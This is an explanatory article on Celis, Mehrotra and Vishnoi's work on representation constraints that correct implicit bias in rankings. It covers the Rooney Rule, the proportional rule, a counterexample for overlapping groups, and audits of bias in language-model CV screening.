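# Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi on correcting implicit bias in rankings with representation constraints

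## How the paper models undervalued candidates in a ranking

Implicit bias is an unconscious tendency to attach certain qualities, or the lack of them, to members of a social group. An employer with such a bias misjudges some candidates and ranks stronger people below weaker ones, which harms the employer too. In *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) study a rule that sets a minimum number of people from the undervalued group in the first place, the first two places, the first three, and so on down the list, but otherwise leaves the ranking to the employer's judgement. They ask when a list made under this rule has more real merit near the top than the list the employer would have made freely.

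### The Rooney Rule as a mathematical question

An earlier version of this idea is the Rooney Rule in American football. In 2002 the National Football League, under pressure over how few of its head coaches were African-American, began requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach. Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Pinterest later adopted versions that also cover women. Celis and colleagues cite a rise in the share of African-American coaches from 6% to 22% between 2002 and 2006, but this comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from that of other changes in those years.

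Supporters of the rule hold that it offsets a bias that keeps good people off shortlists. Critics reply that an all-majority shortlist may simply contain the strongest applicants, especially when few people from outside the majority applied. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, modeled the dispute mathematically. In their model, a committee picks k finalists, at least two, from two groups of applicants. The affected group, whose members the committee undervalues, is r times as large as the other, with r at most 1. Each applicant has a latent utility, the true value they would contribute, which the committee does not see. All these values come from one power-law distribution, in which a few people have far higher values than the rest. The chance that a value exceeds t is t^−(1+δ), so a smaller δ means more extreme outliers. The model uses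 a power law because lifetime citations, downloads and sales roughly follow one.

The committee judges the larger group correctly and multiplies the latent utility of everyone in the affected group by a bias factor β between 0 and 1. The result is the candidate's observed utility. (In the 2018 paper β is greater than 1 and divides, so a β of 2 there is a β of 1/2 here.)

The rule matters only when all k finalists come from the larger group. The committee must then replace its lowest-rated finalist with the affected-group candidate it rates highest. Whether the swap is a gain depends on the two candidates' expected latent utilities, given that the committee's original choice implies that β times the affected-group candidate's utility is less than the dropped finalist's utility.

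The easiest case is extreme bias, where β is practically 0, with two finalists. The committee picks the two best candidates from the larger group, unless the rule makes it replace the second with the best candidate from the affected group. In a large pool, the second-best candidate in the larger group has δ/(1+δ) times the expected merit of the best, while the best candidate in the affected group has r^(1/(1+δ)) times as much. The rule therefore raises expected merit exactly when r > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ). At δ = 1, the affected group has to be more than a quarter the size of the other. At δ = 0.1, about 7% is enough, because there are so many outliers that the best person in a small group often beats the second-best in a big one.

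For ordinary amounts of bias the condition is messier. Write a for δ/(1+δ) and c for r·β^(1+δ). With two finalists and a large pool, the rule raises expected latent utility if and only if

r^(1/(1+δ)) · [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−a) · (1 + a/(1+c))] > a · (1+c)^(−1−a).

With groups of equal size and δ = 1, the rule improves the chosen pair on average once β falls below about 0.54. If a committee marks the affected group down by only a third (β = 2/3), the rule would on average lead it to pick a slightly weaker pair. Even when the rule helps on average, not every swap it forces is an improvement; at β = 1/2, with the same groups and δ, about 61% are.

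In this model, the case for the rule always gets stronger as bias increases or the shortlist gets longer. Changing the shape of the distribution, set by δ, can strengthen or weaken it. With r = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the rule lowers expected merit at δ = 0.5 and raises it at δ = 1, while at δ = 3 no amount of bias would make the rule raise it. The rule can fail when δ is very small because the candidates lie so far apart that bias seldom changes who wins, and when δ is large because the runner-up from the bigger group is usually the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if latent utility has a ceiling, then with two finalists, equal groups and a large enough pool, the rule helps under any bias that pushes the affected group's observed values strictly below that ceiling.

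### From a shortlist to a ranking

A shortlist has no order, but recruiters mostly meet candidates in one, and they pay less attention the further down they read. Celis and colleagues therefore give each place j a position discount v_j, a weight that never rises from one place to the next. The latent utility of a whole ranking is the sum, over all places, of the discount times the latent utility of the person in that place:

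W = v_1·w(1) + v_2·w(2) + … + v_n·w(n).

Common choices for the discount at place k are 1/log(k+1), which is standard for evaluating search engines, and 1/k. If every discount equals 1, order doesn't matter and the problem is again to pick a shortlist.

The ranking model also allows overlapping groups. Each group has its own bias factor, and the factors are multiplied together for a person who belongs to more than one group. With factors of 0.8 and 0.5, someone in both groups with a latent utility of 10 appears to have a utility of 4. It is plausible that people in two undervalued groups face more bias than people in one, but multiplying the factors is an assumption made for convenience.

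A representation constraint sets, for a given group and for every k, a minimum number of that group's members among the first k places. The Rooney Rule is the special case where the minimum is one when k covers every place in the ranking and zero for smaller k. The evaluator still chooses the permitted ranking with the highest total *observed* utility. Celis and colleagues compare that ranking's total *latent* utility with the highest that any ranking could reach. The constraint does not require the evaluator to become less biased, so the paper focuses on the gap between these two latent totals.

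In a small example, group A has three candidates with latent utilities of 9, 6 and 3, and group B has three with 10, 7 and 4. The ranking has four places, with discounts 4, 3, 2 and 1. The best ranking is B10, A9, B7, A6, with a latent utility of 40 + 27 + 14 + 6 = 87. A biased evaluator halves the utilities of everyone in B, so that they appear to be 5, 3.5 and 2. The evaluator therefore chooses A9, A6, B10, B7, which has a latent utility of 36 + 18 + 20 + 7 = 81. The evaluator considers the best ranking worse than this one, because its observed utility is 60 rather than 67.5.

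Both lists contain the same four people, so the whole loss of 6 comes from their order. A plain Rooney Rule would change nothing here, since two B candidates are already on the list. Suppose that at least one of the first two places must go to B. The evaluator, still biased, moves B10 into second place ahead of A6 to give up as little observed utility as possible. The ranking becomes A9, B10, A6, B7, worth 85. Celis and colleagues prove that, under their model, some set of minimums always recovers the full utility, which is 87 here.

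The loss grows in steps as β falls, because a bias costs nothing until it is strong enough to put two people in the wrong order:

| Bias factor β | Evaluator's ranking without a constraint | Latent utility |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.90 | B10, A9, B7, A6 | 87 |
| 0.86 to 0.90 | A9, B10, B7, A6 | 86 |
| 0.60 to 0.86 | A9, B10, A6, B7 | 85 |
| 0.43 to 0.60 | A9, A6, B10, B7 | 81 |
| 0.30 to 0.43 | A9, A6, B10, A3 | 77 |
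| below 0.30 | A9, A6, A3, B10 | 70 |

### Merit as one non-negative number

Latent utility in the model must be a single number that is never negative, because multiplying by β lowers a score only if the score is above zero. In the Indian engineering entrance exam that Celis and colleagues use as test data, the lowest total is −86, and an evaluator with a β of 1/2 would raise it to −43. Adding 86 to every score would remove the negative values, but it would also change how many points β takes away. A candidate with 170 points loses 85 on the original scale and 128 on the shifted one. A bias factor is therefore meaningful only on a scale with a natural zero, like citations or revenue, and most exam scores and interview ratings have none.

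### Everyone in a group scaled alike

A common factor preserves the order within each group. The evaluator may rank B10 below A6 but never below B7. This is why a constraint that only counts group members can be so effective. Once it reserves a place for group B, the evaluator fills that place with the group's best remaining candidate.

Real evaluators are noisier than the model assumes. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, summarise studies of American and European research funders in which two reviewers' scores for the same proposal often correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4. Two reviewers will therefore often order the members of one group differently, and representation constraints can't correct this because they only set how many candidates from each group appear.

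The evidence for the multiplier is thinner than its use suggests. Celis and colleagues took it from Kleinberg and Raghavan and trace it to Wennerås and Wold (1997). *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* studied 62 men and 52 women who applied for 20 fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council, which went to 16 men and four women. Wennerås and Wold obtained the reviewers' scores through a court ruling and regressed the score for scientific competence, on a scale from 0 to 4, on each applicant's publications and on other factors such as field, university and evaluation committee. In their best-fitting model, a man received 0.21 points more than a woman with the same record. One "impact point", meaning one paper in a journal with an impact factor of 1, added 0.0033 points, so a woman needed about 64 extra impact points to get the same score as a man. The average applicant had 40. The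 famous claim that women had to be 2.5 times as productive as men comes from (40 + 64)/40.

That is a fixed penalty, though, rather than a constant factor. A woman with 104 impact points got the same score as a man with 40, which gives a β of 0.38. A woman with 164 got the same score as a man with 100, which gives a β of 0.61. All the regressions were linear, so the study doesn't directly support using one β for every level of merit. This may matter less for rankings, because a fixed penalty, like a constant factor, doesn't change the order within a group.

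Whether the penalty existed at all is now in dispute. Sandström (2024), in *Reproducibility*, went back to the applications and assessment sheets in the Swedish National Archives, reported several errors in the original data, and found after a normalisation that the relationship ran against men. In a later, milder summary of the published reanalysis, *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, Sandström writes that the original calculations do reproduce, but that the gender effect largely disappears once the model allows for differences between committees and fields. Preclinical researchers published often and in international journals, while behavioural and social medicine relied more on national journals and report series, which an impact-factor count misses. Wennerås and Wold had entered field and committee in their regressions, so the disagreement seems to be over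 whether an impact point is worth the same across fields and committees. Sandström's two accounts differ on whether a gap remains and whom it disadvantages, but neither supports the figure of 2.5.

Newer data from the Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university, again suggest a bias in favour of men. Holst and Hägg (2017), in *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position*, updated the 1997 study with applications there. *Gender Bias Impacts Top-Merited Candidates* separately compares men's and women's bibliometric scores with external reviewers' ratings, using 360 applicants from 2014 to 2017, and finds the bias among the strongest candidates. If the gap does widen with merit, that fits a multiplier better than anything in the 1997 regression does.

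Three years after the ranking paper, Celis, Mehrotra, Vishnoi and Amit Kumar tried to derive such distortions instead of assuming them, in *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023). In their model, an evaluator chooses the distribution of their estimates to keep the expected error small. Gathering information takes effort, so the estimates must keep at least a certain spread, which is larger for groups the evaluator finds harder to learn about. The evaluator is also averse to risk and weighs an overestimate more heavily than an underestimate, by a factor that can also differ by group. For bell-shaped and power-law distributions of merit, a higher aversion to overestimates lowers the average estimate. Depending on how one measures error, the model yields multiplicative bias, additive bias or extra noise as special cases. On the exam scores, a citation dataset and synthetic data, it fitted the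 biased distributions more closely than either the plain multiplier or a model with noise alone. A more flexible model can be expected to fit better, but the result does suggest that skew and noise occur together, and the noise is the part that disrupts the order of candidates within a group.

### Known groups, and a known direction of bias

Enforcing a minimum requires knowing who belongs to which group. Employers can ask applicants, who can decline to answer. Celis and colleagues had this problem with their citation data, which did not record gender. They inferred it from first names and dropped every author whose name was ambiguous.

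Choosing the constraints also requires knowing which group the evaluator undervalues, though not by how much. If the evaluator in the six-candidate example halved group A's scores instead, the ranking would be B10, B7, A9, B4, worth 83 instead of 87. A minimum for group B would not correct this, and one high enough to change the ranking would lower its value further.

Field experiments with matched applications have found racial and gender disparities in hiring by human employers. The direction of such disparities is much harder to predict when a language model does the screening. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, 2026) took 572 CVs from 11 occupations and changed only the candidate's apparent gender, ethnicity or origin, either with a line at the top or through the name. Four systems then scored each version from 0 to 100 for fit with a job description. Two were compact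 "decision models", which return probabilities for preset answers without writing text, and two were general models from OpenAI's GPT-6 family.

One of the decision models, JEV, gave women's names 0.16 points more than men's and Black candidates' names 0.24 points more than White candidates' names. Asian names lost 0.11 points. The other, Laya, scored women's and Black candidates' names slightly lower, by less than 0.1 points. For a CV that scores around 50, JEV's gap between Black and White names corresponds to a β of about 0.995, with White candidates as the affected group. Neither GPT-6 model showed a statistically significant effect on scores or ranks, but their shortlists varied between runs. When Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same CVs seven times, on average 18% of the usual top five dropped out of a given run's shortlist with one model and 30% with the other. Variation this large could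 hide a small bias in either direction. Ul Haq and colleagues also cite recent work on models released after 2024 in which the pattern of bias has changed between generations, sometimes in favour of groups that earlier models had marked down. An employer who set a minimum based on an older audit could therefore be correcting for a bias that the current model no longer has.

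## Constraints set with knowledge of true merit

Suppose the person who sets the representation constraints knows every candidate's latent utility, but the evaluator who ranks the candidates is still biased. Celis and colleagues state in Theorem 3.1 that, for any latent utilities, this person can choose constraints that make the evaluator produce a ranking with the highest possible latent utility. The same constraints work for every set of bias factors between 0 and 1. Nobody could choose constraints this way in practice, but the theorem separates the question of whether constraints on group counts can correct the bias from the question of how to choose them without knowing merit. The theorem is correct when each candidate belongs to at most one group, but Celis and colleagues also state it for overlapping groups, where it is false.

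### Copying the best ranking's group counts

Each group's minimum for the first k places is the number of its members in those places in the best ranking. In the six-candidate example the best ranking is B10, A9, B7, A6, so the minimums for group B are 1, 1, 2 and 2. An evaluator who halves B's utilities must now put B10 first. A9 comes second, because the minimum is still 1 and the evaluator values B7 at only 3.5. B7 must come third, and A6 takes fourth place over B4, which the evaluator values at 2. The resulting ranking is worth 87, up from 81 without constraints. With β at 0.01 the same minimums also give 87, up from 70.

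Because bias leaves the order within each group intact, the evaluator fills each group's places with the right people. It remains to show that the evaluator will not depart from the best ranking's group counts. Write S_k for the total utility of the first k people. The utility of the whole ranking is then

W = (v_1 − v_2)·S_1 + (v_2 − v_3)·S_2 + … + v_n·S_n,

and none of these weights is negative, because the discounts never rise. A ranking with the highest S_k for every k therefore has the highest W.

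Any other ranking that meets the minimums has at least as many people from each affected group in its first k places as the best ranking does. If the counts differ, it has replaced some unaffected candidates with extra members of affected groups. These extra members have no more latent utility than the people they replaced, or the best ranking would have included them, and the evaluator values them even less. So among the rankings the rule permits, the best one also looks best to the biased evaluator. This argument doesn't depend on the size of β, so one set of minimums works for every value of β.

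The rule-writer needs to know only the order in which the groups appear in the best ranking (here B, A, B, A), not the scores. Adding minimums of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for group A would fully determine this order, so the rule would also correct an evaluator who undervalued A instead of B. But the group order depends on everyone's merit, so nobody can work out these minimums in a real selection, as Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi point out in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022).

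### A counterexample with overlapping groups

The following example, which is not in the paper, has four candidates and three groups. The bias factors are 0.1 for G1, 0.1 for G2 and 0.9 for G3.

| Candidate | Groups | Latent utility | Observed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | G1 | 10 | 1 |
| Q | G2 | 9 | 0.9 |
| R | G1 and G2 | 8 | 0.08 |
| S | G3 | 7 | 6.3 |

The ranking has two places, with discounts 2 and 1. The best ranking is P, Q, with a latent utility of 2 × 10 + 1 × 9 = 29. It has a member of G1 first and a member of G2 second, so the copied minimums for the first place and the first two places are 1 and 1 for G1, 0 and 1 for G2, and 0 and 0 for G3.

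The ranking R, S meets all of these constraints, because R counts towards both G1 and G2. The evaluator values it at 2 × 0.08 + 6.3 = 6.46 and P, Q at 2 × 1 + 0.9 = 2.9. The evaluator therefore chooses R, S, which has a latent utility of only 2 × 8 + 7 = 23.

Other minimums for the three groups can't produce P, Q either. At each place R, S has at least as many members of every group as P, Q does, so any minimums that permit P, Q also permit R, S, and the evaluator prefers R, S. The copied minimums even do worse than no rule at all:

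| Rule | Evaluator's ranking | Latent utility |
|---|---|---|
| No minimums | S, P | 24 |
| G1: one in first place | P, S | 27 |
| Minimums copied from the best ranking | R, S | 23 |
| G1: one in first place, two in the first two | P, R | 28 |
| "G1 only": one in first place; "G2 only": one in the first two | P, Q | 29 |

The failure doesn't depend on the order of the places. In an unordered shortlist of two, the best pair is still P and Q, and the evaluator still prefers R and S under any minimums that allow both pairs. G3 doesn't matter much either, since S could instead be someone who faces no bias. The example does need severe bias. If the factors for G1 and G2 were both 0.3, P and Q would look better than R and S (8.7 against 7.74), and the copied minimums would work. They stop working once both factors fall below about 0.25, whereas the theorem covers every factor between 0 and 1.

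The error in the proof is in a step that swaps two candidates. Celis and colleagues go down the ranking and stop at the first place where the evaluator's candidate and the best ranking's candidate have different group memberships. If the evaluator's candidate lacks one of the other's groups, the ranking misses that group's minimum, so the rule excludes it. The evaluator's candidate must then have all of the other's groups and at least one more, as R has G2 in addition to P's G1. They then swap the two candidates, which raises observed utility, and argue that the new ranking still meets every minimum because the number of people from the extra groups can only increase. But that number can fall, since putting P in R's place gives P, S, which has nobody from G2. The case never arises when everyone belongs to exactly one group, so there the proof doesn't depend on the faulty step.

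Later work by members of the same team has not corrected the theorem. In 2022, Mehrotra and colleagues repeated that, for any utilities and any amount of bias, some set of group-by-group minimums achieves the optimum in the ranking problem with overlapping groups. Two 2023 papers, discussed below, cite the 2020 results without amending them.

Intersectional constraints fix this problem by setting a separate minimum for each combination of memberships (G1 only, G2 only, both, and so on). Every candidate has exactly one combination, and everyone with the same combination faces the same total bias, so the combinations behave like separate groups and the theorem holds for them. *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2023) uses the same method to extend its own results to overlapping groups. With p groups there can be up to 2^p combinations,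 but the number that contain any candidates is never larger than the number of candidates.

### Overlapping groups when merit is unknown

Mehrotra and colleagues compare the two kinds of minimum for a rule-writer who knows nothing about individual merit. Their evaluator selects n people from a pool of m without ranking them. Each person's latent utility is an independent draw from the same distribution, regardless of group. They measure success by the utility ratio, the share of the best possible latent utility that the evaluator's selection achieves on average.

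Their negative result is for two affected groups and merit spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of the pool selected must lie between some η and 1 − η, and each of the four combinations must contain more than a fraction ρ of the pool. In a large enough pool, whatever minimums the rule sets for the two groups, the utility ratio is then at most

1 − [(ρ/3) · min(η, 1 − η) · (1 − β_1) · (1 − β_2)]².

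The bound doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so the loss never disappears however many people apply. But the guaranteed loss is tiny. For example, it is only about 0.01% if the evaluator selects half the pool, the four combinations are equal in size, and both bias factors are 1/2.

For the same half-and-quarters case, Mehrotra and colleagues also prove that the utility ratio can't exceed 8/9 + (3/2)·max(β_1, β_2). As both factors approach zero, even the best group-by-group minimums therefore lose at least a ninth. Above a β of about 0.07, however, this bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. To see what happens at ordinary levels of bias, one can use a step from their proof, which turns the problem for a very large pool into a choice of how many people to take from each combination. Solving that problem directly gives these utility ratios:

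| Both bias factors | No rule | Each group's share of the pool as its minimum | Best group-by-group minimums | Minimums for each combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 86.4% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 93.6% | 100% |
| close to 0 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 88.9% | 100% |

The bottom row is easiest to follow with 400 applicants, 200 places and 100 people in each combination. The best selection takes about 50 from each. Suppose the rule requires 100 people from each affected group, in proportion to its share of the pool. An extremely biased evaluator first takes all 100 people who belong to neither group. The other 100 places then have to satisfy both minimums, which is possible only by taking everyone who belongs to both groups, since each of them counts twice. R also counted twice in the four-candidate example. People who belong to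 just one group get no places, however good they are. Lowering both minimums to 67 gives a better selection, because the evaluator then takes about 33 people from each of the three affected combinations.

The advantage of intersectional constraints, which Mehrotra and colleagues call substantial, is substantial here only when the bias is severe. At a β of 1/2, ordinary group minimums recover all but 0.4% of the possible merit, so the case for counting combinations of groups separately would have to rest mainly on something other than merit, such as fairness to the people in them.

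Their positive result is more general. It covers any number of groups, any amount of bias and any continuous distribution of non-negative merit, provided the share selected doesn't shrink towards zero as the pool grows. For any small tolerance ε, a large enough pool has a utility ratio of at least 1 − ε if the minimum for a combination of size s is

n · [(1 − ε)·s/m + ε/2^p],

or the whole combination if it has fewer people than that. This is close to proportional, with a small bonus for small combinations. They need it because chance affects them more: if 40 of 1,000 applicants belong to both groups, the best 100 will contain four of them on average, but two or six would be unremarkable. With ε at 0.05, and the other combinations numbering 160, 200 and 600, the minimums come to about 5, 16, 20 and 58. Before rounding they add up to exactly 100, which is every place there is. So these "minimums"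 are really quotas, including one for people who face no bias, and the evaluator decides only whom to take within each combination.

How the two biases combine determines whether such detail is necessary. Take four people who all have the latent utility of the weakest person in the best selection. One belongs to neither group, one to the first only, one to the second only, and one to both. Call their observed utilities b_00, b_10, b_01 and b_11. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that group-by-group minimums leave a lasting loss whenever b_00 − b_10 − b_01 + b_11 differs from zero, and that proportional ones recover almost everything when it equals zero. (This requires a distribution that is nowhere too thin, so it covers power laws with a cut-off but not the unlimited one in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.)

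If the bias factors multiply, the expression equals (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2) times the latent utility, which is positive whenever both groups face bias. If the biases are fixed deductions that add up, like the one Wennerås and Wold estimated, the expression is zero and combinations don't need to be counted separately.

### Why no fixed rule is exact

Even when groups don't overlap, the minimums that restore the best ranking change with the candidates' merits. Celis and colleagues show that this is unavoidable with an example of two candidates (Fact 8.16). One candidate faces no bias, the other has a β of 1/4, and the two places have discounts 2 and 1. The unaffected candidate should come first if they have a merit of 2 and the affected candidate has a merit of 1, and second if the merits are swapped. The best ranking is worth 5 in both cases.

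A rule that is exact in both situations must permit both orders. The evaluator then always puts the unaffected candidate first, because even when the affected candidate has merit 2 and the other has merit 1, the evaluator sees the 2 as 0.5. In that case the ranking is worth 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 instead of 5. Reserving first place for the affected candidate fixes this, but causes the same loss when the unaffected candidate is stronger. The argument applies to every fixed list of permitted rankings, so a different kind of constraint would not help.

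In the worst case, the loss is much greater than one fifth. Mehrotra and Vishnoi state that if merits and group memberships can both be arbitrary, no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best possible utility. Suppose two candidates from different groups compete for one place, and the evaluator scores each at 0.01. One may have a true merit of 1, multiplied by a β of 0.01, while the other's score is correct. The scores are the same whichever candidate is undervalued, so any method of choosing between them will sometimes pick the one worth 0.01. In *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias*, Boehmer, Celis and colleagues (2023) likewise conclude that when a committee is chosen from many biased rankings, representation constraints can't guarantee even a small fraction of the optimum without assumptions about how the rankings arise and how bias distorts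 them.

These papers therefore measure a rule's average performance, which requires some assumption that merit and group membership are unrelated. The 2020 and 2022 papers assume that everyone's merit is drawn from the same distribution. Mehrotra and Vishnoi make a weaker assumption, allowing any merits as long as group membership is assigned as if at random.

In the two-candidate example, if both situations are equally likely, permitting both orders and reserving the first place each have an average value of 4.5, so averaging doesn't help. It does help in long lists, where the number of affected-group members among the best k candidates usually stays close to its average. A rule-writer can then roughly predict the best ranking's group counts without knowing anyone's merit.

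## The proportional rule and when it recovers utility

Celis and colleagues add two assumptions to predict how many candidates from each group the best ranking would include without knowing anyone's merit. The first is that every candidate belongs to exactly one of two groups, only one of which faces bias. The second is that all latent utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so merit does not depend on a candidate's group. This second assumption would fail if, for example, members of one group were less prepared for the job because they had less access to good schools.

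### A sorted list coloured at random

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 750 from the unaffected group and 250 from the affected one, and they are ranked by latent utility. Since group and latent utility are unrelated, every way of placing the 250 affected candidates in this list is equally likely. This is true however utility is distributed, so the probability of finding a given number of affected candidates in any part of the list is the same for a power-law distribution as for a uniform one.

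Theorem 3.2 follows from this picture. If the groups have m_a unaffected and m_b affected members, the average number of affected candidates in the first k places of the best ranking is

k · m_b/(m_a + m_b),

which is 25 for the first 100 places here. The affected candidates are also evenly spaced on average. The best of them comes at about place 4, the second-best at about place 8, and so on.

The count varies around this average. Celis and colleagues show that the chance of falling at least d below it is at most e^(−2(d²−1)/k), for any d of 2 or more. For the first 100 places and d = 10, this bound is 14%, but the true chance of 15 or fewer affected candidates is about 1%. In about 96% of pools, the count in those 100 places is between 17 and 33. The average is much less reliable near the top. The first four places contain one affected candidate on average, but in 32% of pools they contain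 none.

These averages suggest the proportional rule. For every k, at least αk of the first k candidates must come from the affected group, where α is that group's share of the pool. The rule sets no minimum for the other group.

### The guarantee for uniform merit

Theorem 3.3 concerns the ranking that a biased evaluator produces under this rule. It assumes that merit is uniform between 0 and 1, that β is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1, and that the ranking has no more places (n) than either group has members. It also puts two conditions on the position discounts. They must fall by smaller and smaller steps, and the total fall must be small compared with their sum:

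(v_1 − v_n)/(v_1 + … + v_n) = O(n^−ε) for some ε > 0,

where O(n^−ε) means at most a constant times n^−ε. The expected latent utility under the proportional rule is then

(best possible expected utility) · (1 − O(n^(−ε/2) + n^(−1))).

The logarithmic discount satisfies the conditions for any ε below 1, so the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. For a discount of 1/√k, ε is 1/2 and the error shrinks like n^(−1/4), so making the list 16 times as long only halves the error. The discount 1/k doesn't satisfy the conditions, because its sum grows like the logarithm of n and the ratio therefore falls more slowly than any power of n. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate the error for a list of 50 people.

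Celis and colleagues prove the theorem in full for two groups of n people each and n places, and outline how to extend it. They first show that without a rule, an evaluator would almost certainly put too few affected candidates above any cutoff in the list. Under the rule, the evaluator therefore includes only as many as required, and about half of each stretch of the ranking comes from each group.

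Bias has not changed the order within either group, so the i-th best member of each group ends up close to place 2i. This is about where they belong, because the i-th best of n uniform draws averages 1 − i/(n+1) and the 2i-th best of 2n draws averages 1 − 2i/(2n+1), which is almost the same. Some people still stand a few places too high or too low, but the conditions on the discounts keep the resulting loss small. The best ranking has a utility of at least half the sum of the discounts, because its members have an expected merit of at least 1/2. Dividing the loss by this utility gives the error term.

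### Why the rule needs no estimate of β

The rule depends only on group sizes. A lower β makes the evaluator want fewer affected candidates, but once the minimum is binding, lowering β further doesn't change how many the evaluator picks. The value of β also doesn't affect which members of the group the evaluator picks.

Correcting the scores directly would require an estimate of β. Celis and colleagues consider asking interviewers to report their scores so that someone else can rescale them. If β is 1/2 but the person rescaling believes it is 1/4, they will multiply the affected group's scores by four instead of two. The adjusted scores will then be twice their true values, biasing the ranking in the group's favor. Rescaling also fails if an openly prejudiced interviewer gives one group arbitrarily low scores, whereas requiring a minimum level of representation still works if those scores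 keep the group's members in the right order.

### Short lists, steep discounts and rounding

For groups of equal size, a direct calculation that is not in the paper gives a stronger result than Theorem 3.3. In any top k, the evaluator includes the larger of two numbers of affected candidates: the required minimum and the number they would have chosen freely. Bias never raises the free choice above the best number. The evaluator's ranking is therefore never worse than one that follows the minimum exactly, alternating between the groups throughout.

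With M people in each group and at most M places, the i-th affected candidate then stands in place 2i − 1 and has an expected merit of 1 − i/(M+1). The best ranking's expected merit in that place is 1 − (2i−1)/(2M+1), which is higher by less than 1/(2M+1). In the even places, alternation gives a slightly higher expected merit than the best ranking. Over all places, the expected loss is at most 1/(M+1) of the best possible utility, or less than 1% with 100 people in each group. This holds for every β above 0 and every discount that never rises, including 1/k, so the theorem's conditions on β and the discount seem to come from its method of proof.

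The assumption of uniform merit matters more, because it makes the people at the top nearly interchangeable. Celis and colleagues expect similar results for other bounded distributions but say that unbounded ones may need different techniques. (For selection without an order, Mehrotra and colleagues cover every continuous non-negative distribution.)

With unbounded merit, even rounding can matter. The rule requires at least αk affected candidates, and αk is usually not a whole number. With equal groups, the minimum for the first place is half a person, so an affected candidate must come first. The same happens with 250 affected candidates out of 1,000, where the minimum is a quarter of a person. Yet the best applicant comes from the affected group only a quarter of the time.

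Under uniform merit this loses almost no utility, since the best of 250 people has an expected merit of 0.996. The loss is larger with two large groups of equal size whose merit follows Kleinberg and Raghavan's power law with δ = 1, if β is 1/2. Without a rule, the evaluator's first choice then has on average 95% of the merit of the best applicant. Under the literal rule, this drops to 71%, because the evaluator must put the best affected candidate first even when someone in the other group is far better. If first place carries most of the weight, the proportional rule therefore reduces utility more than the bias does. Rounding the minimums down avoids this, since the rule then doesn't constrain who is ranked first.

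### How much utility the bias costs

The theorems show that the rule recovers nearly all the lost utility, but they don't show how large the loss was. The simplest case is an unordered selection of n people from two groups of n, with uniform merit. The evaluator accepts everyone whose observed utility exceeds some cut-off t. This includes a fraction 1 − t of the unaffected group and 1 − t/β of the affected group, whose observed utilities only go up to β. The two fractions must add up to 1 to fill n places, so t = β/(1+β). The affected group then gets β/(1+β) of the places, and the other group gets 1/(1+β).

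The top fraction s of a group with uniform merit has an average merit of 1 − s/2, so it contributes n·s·(1 − s/2). Adding the two groups gives a latent utility of

n · [1 − (1 + β²)/(2(1 + β)²)],

compared with 0.75n for the best selection, which takes half of each group. At β = 1/2, the affected group's share falls from a half to a third, but the selection loses only 3.7% of its utility. At β = 1/4 the share is a fifth and the loss is 12%.

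The loss equals n times the square of the shortfall in the group's share, so small shortfalls reduce utility very little. The first affected candidates to lose their places are near the cut-off, and their replacements are almost as good.

When places are scarce, the selection can exclude a group entirely. With 500 people in each group, 100 places and β = 1/2, no affected candidate can have an observed utility above 0.5. About 250 unaffected candidates do, so unaffected candidates take all 100 places. This selection is worth about 90, while the best one, with about 50 people from each group, is worth 95.

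| Bias factor β | 500 places: affected share | 500 places: utility lost | 100 places: affected share | 100 places: utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 0.1% | 26% | 1.2% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 0.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 12% | 0% | 5.3% |

Once β is much below 0.8, further bias does not lower the utility of the 100-place selection any more, because every affected candidate is already excluded. In the pool of 750 and 250, a β of 1/2 also excludes all of the roughly 25 affected candidates who belong among the best 100, and utility falls by only 1.8%.

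Representation can therefore fall much further than utility. An employer who looks only at the quality of the people hired might not notice a bias that shuts out a whole group. The gain in merit from a proportional rule can also be modest even when its effect on who gets hired is large. The difference between the two effects depends on the distribution of merit. If merit in the two groups of 500 followed the power law with δ = 1, a β of 1/2 would leave the affected group with about 20 of the 100 places, and the loss of utility would still be about 5%.

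### Noisier scores instead of lower ones

An evaluator can also judge one group less accurately without marking it down on average. For example, a recruiter may know universities at home well but have to guess about foreign ones. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies this case. In its model, merit has the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups, and each candidate's score is their merit plus a random error that averages zero. The errors are larger in one group. The evaluator doesn't know this, or can't use group membership, and selects the candidates with the highest scores.

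If fewer than half of the applicants get in, the evaluator takes too many people from the noisier group, since large errors produce more very high scores. If more than half get in, the evaluator takes too few, because large errors also produce more very low scores. Emelianov and colleagues prove that accepting the same fraction of each group raises average merit in both cases. If exactly half get in, the fractions are already equal, so the requirement changes nothing. Weaker rules, such as the American guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's, raise average merit less but never lower it.

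One of their examples has 40% of applicants in the noisier group. The errors there have a standard deviation three times that of merit, against a fifth of it in the other group. If one in ten applicants gets in, their model gives these results:

| How the evaluator chooses | Share from the noisier group | Average merit, in standard deviations above the pool's average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 93% | 0.57 |
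| Highest scores, with equal selection rates | 40% | 1.25 |
| Highest expected merit, given each group's noise | under 1% | 1.47 |
| True merit | 40% | 1.75 |

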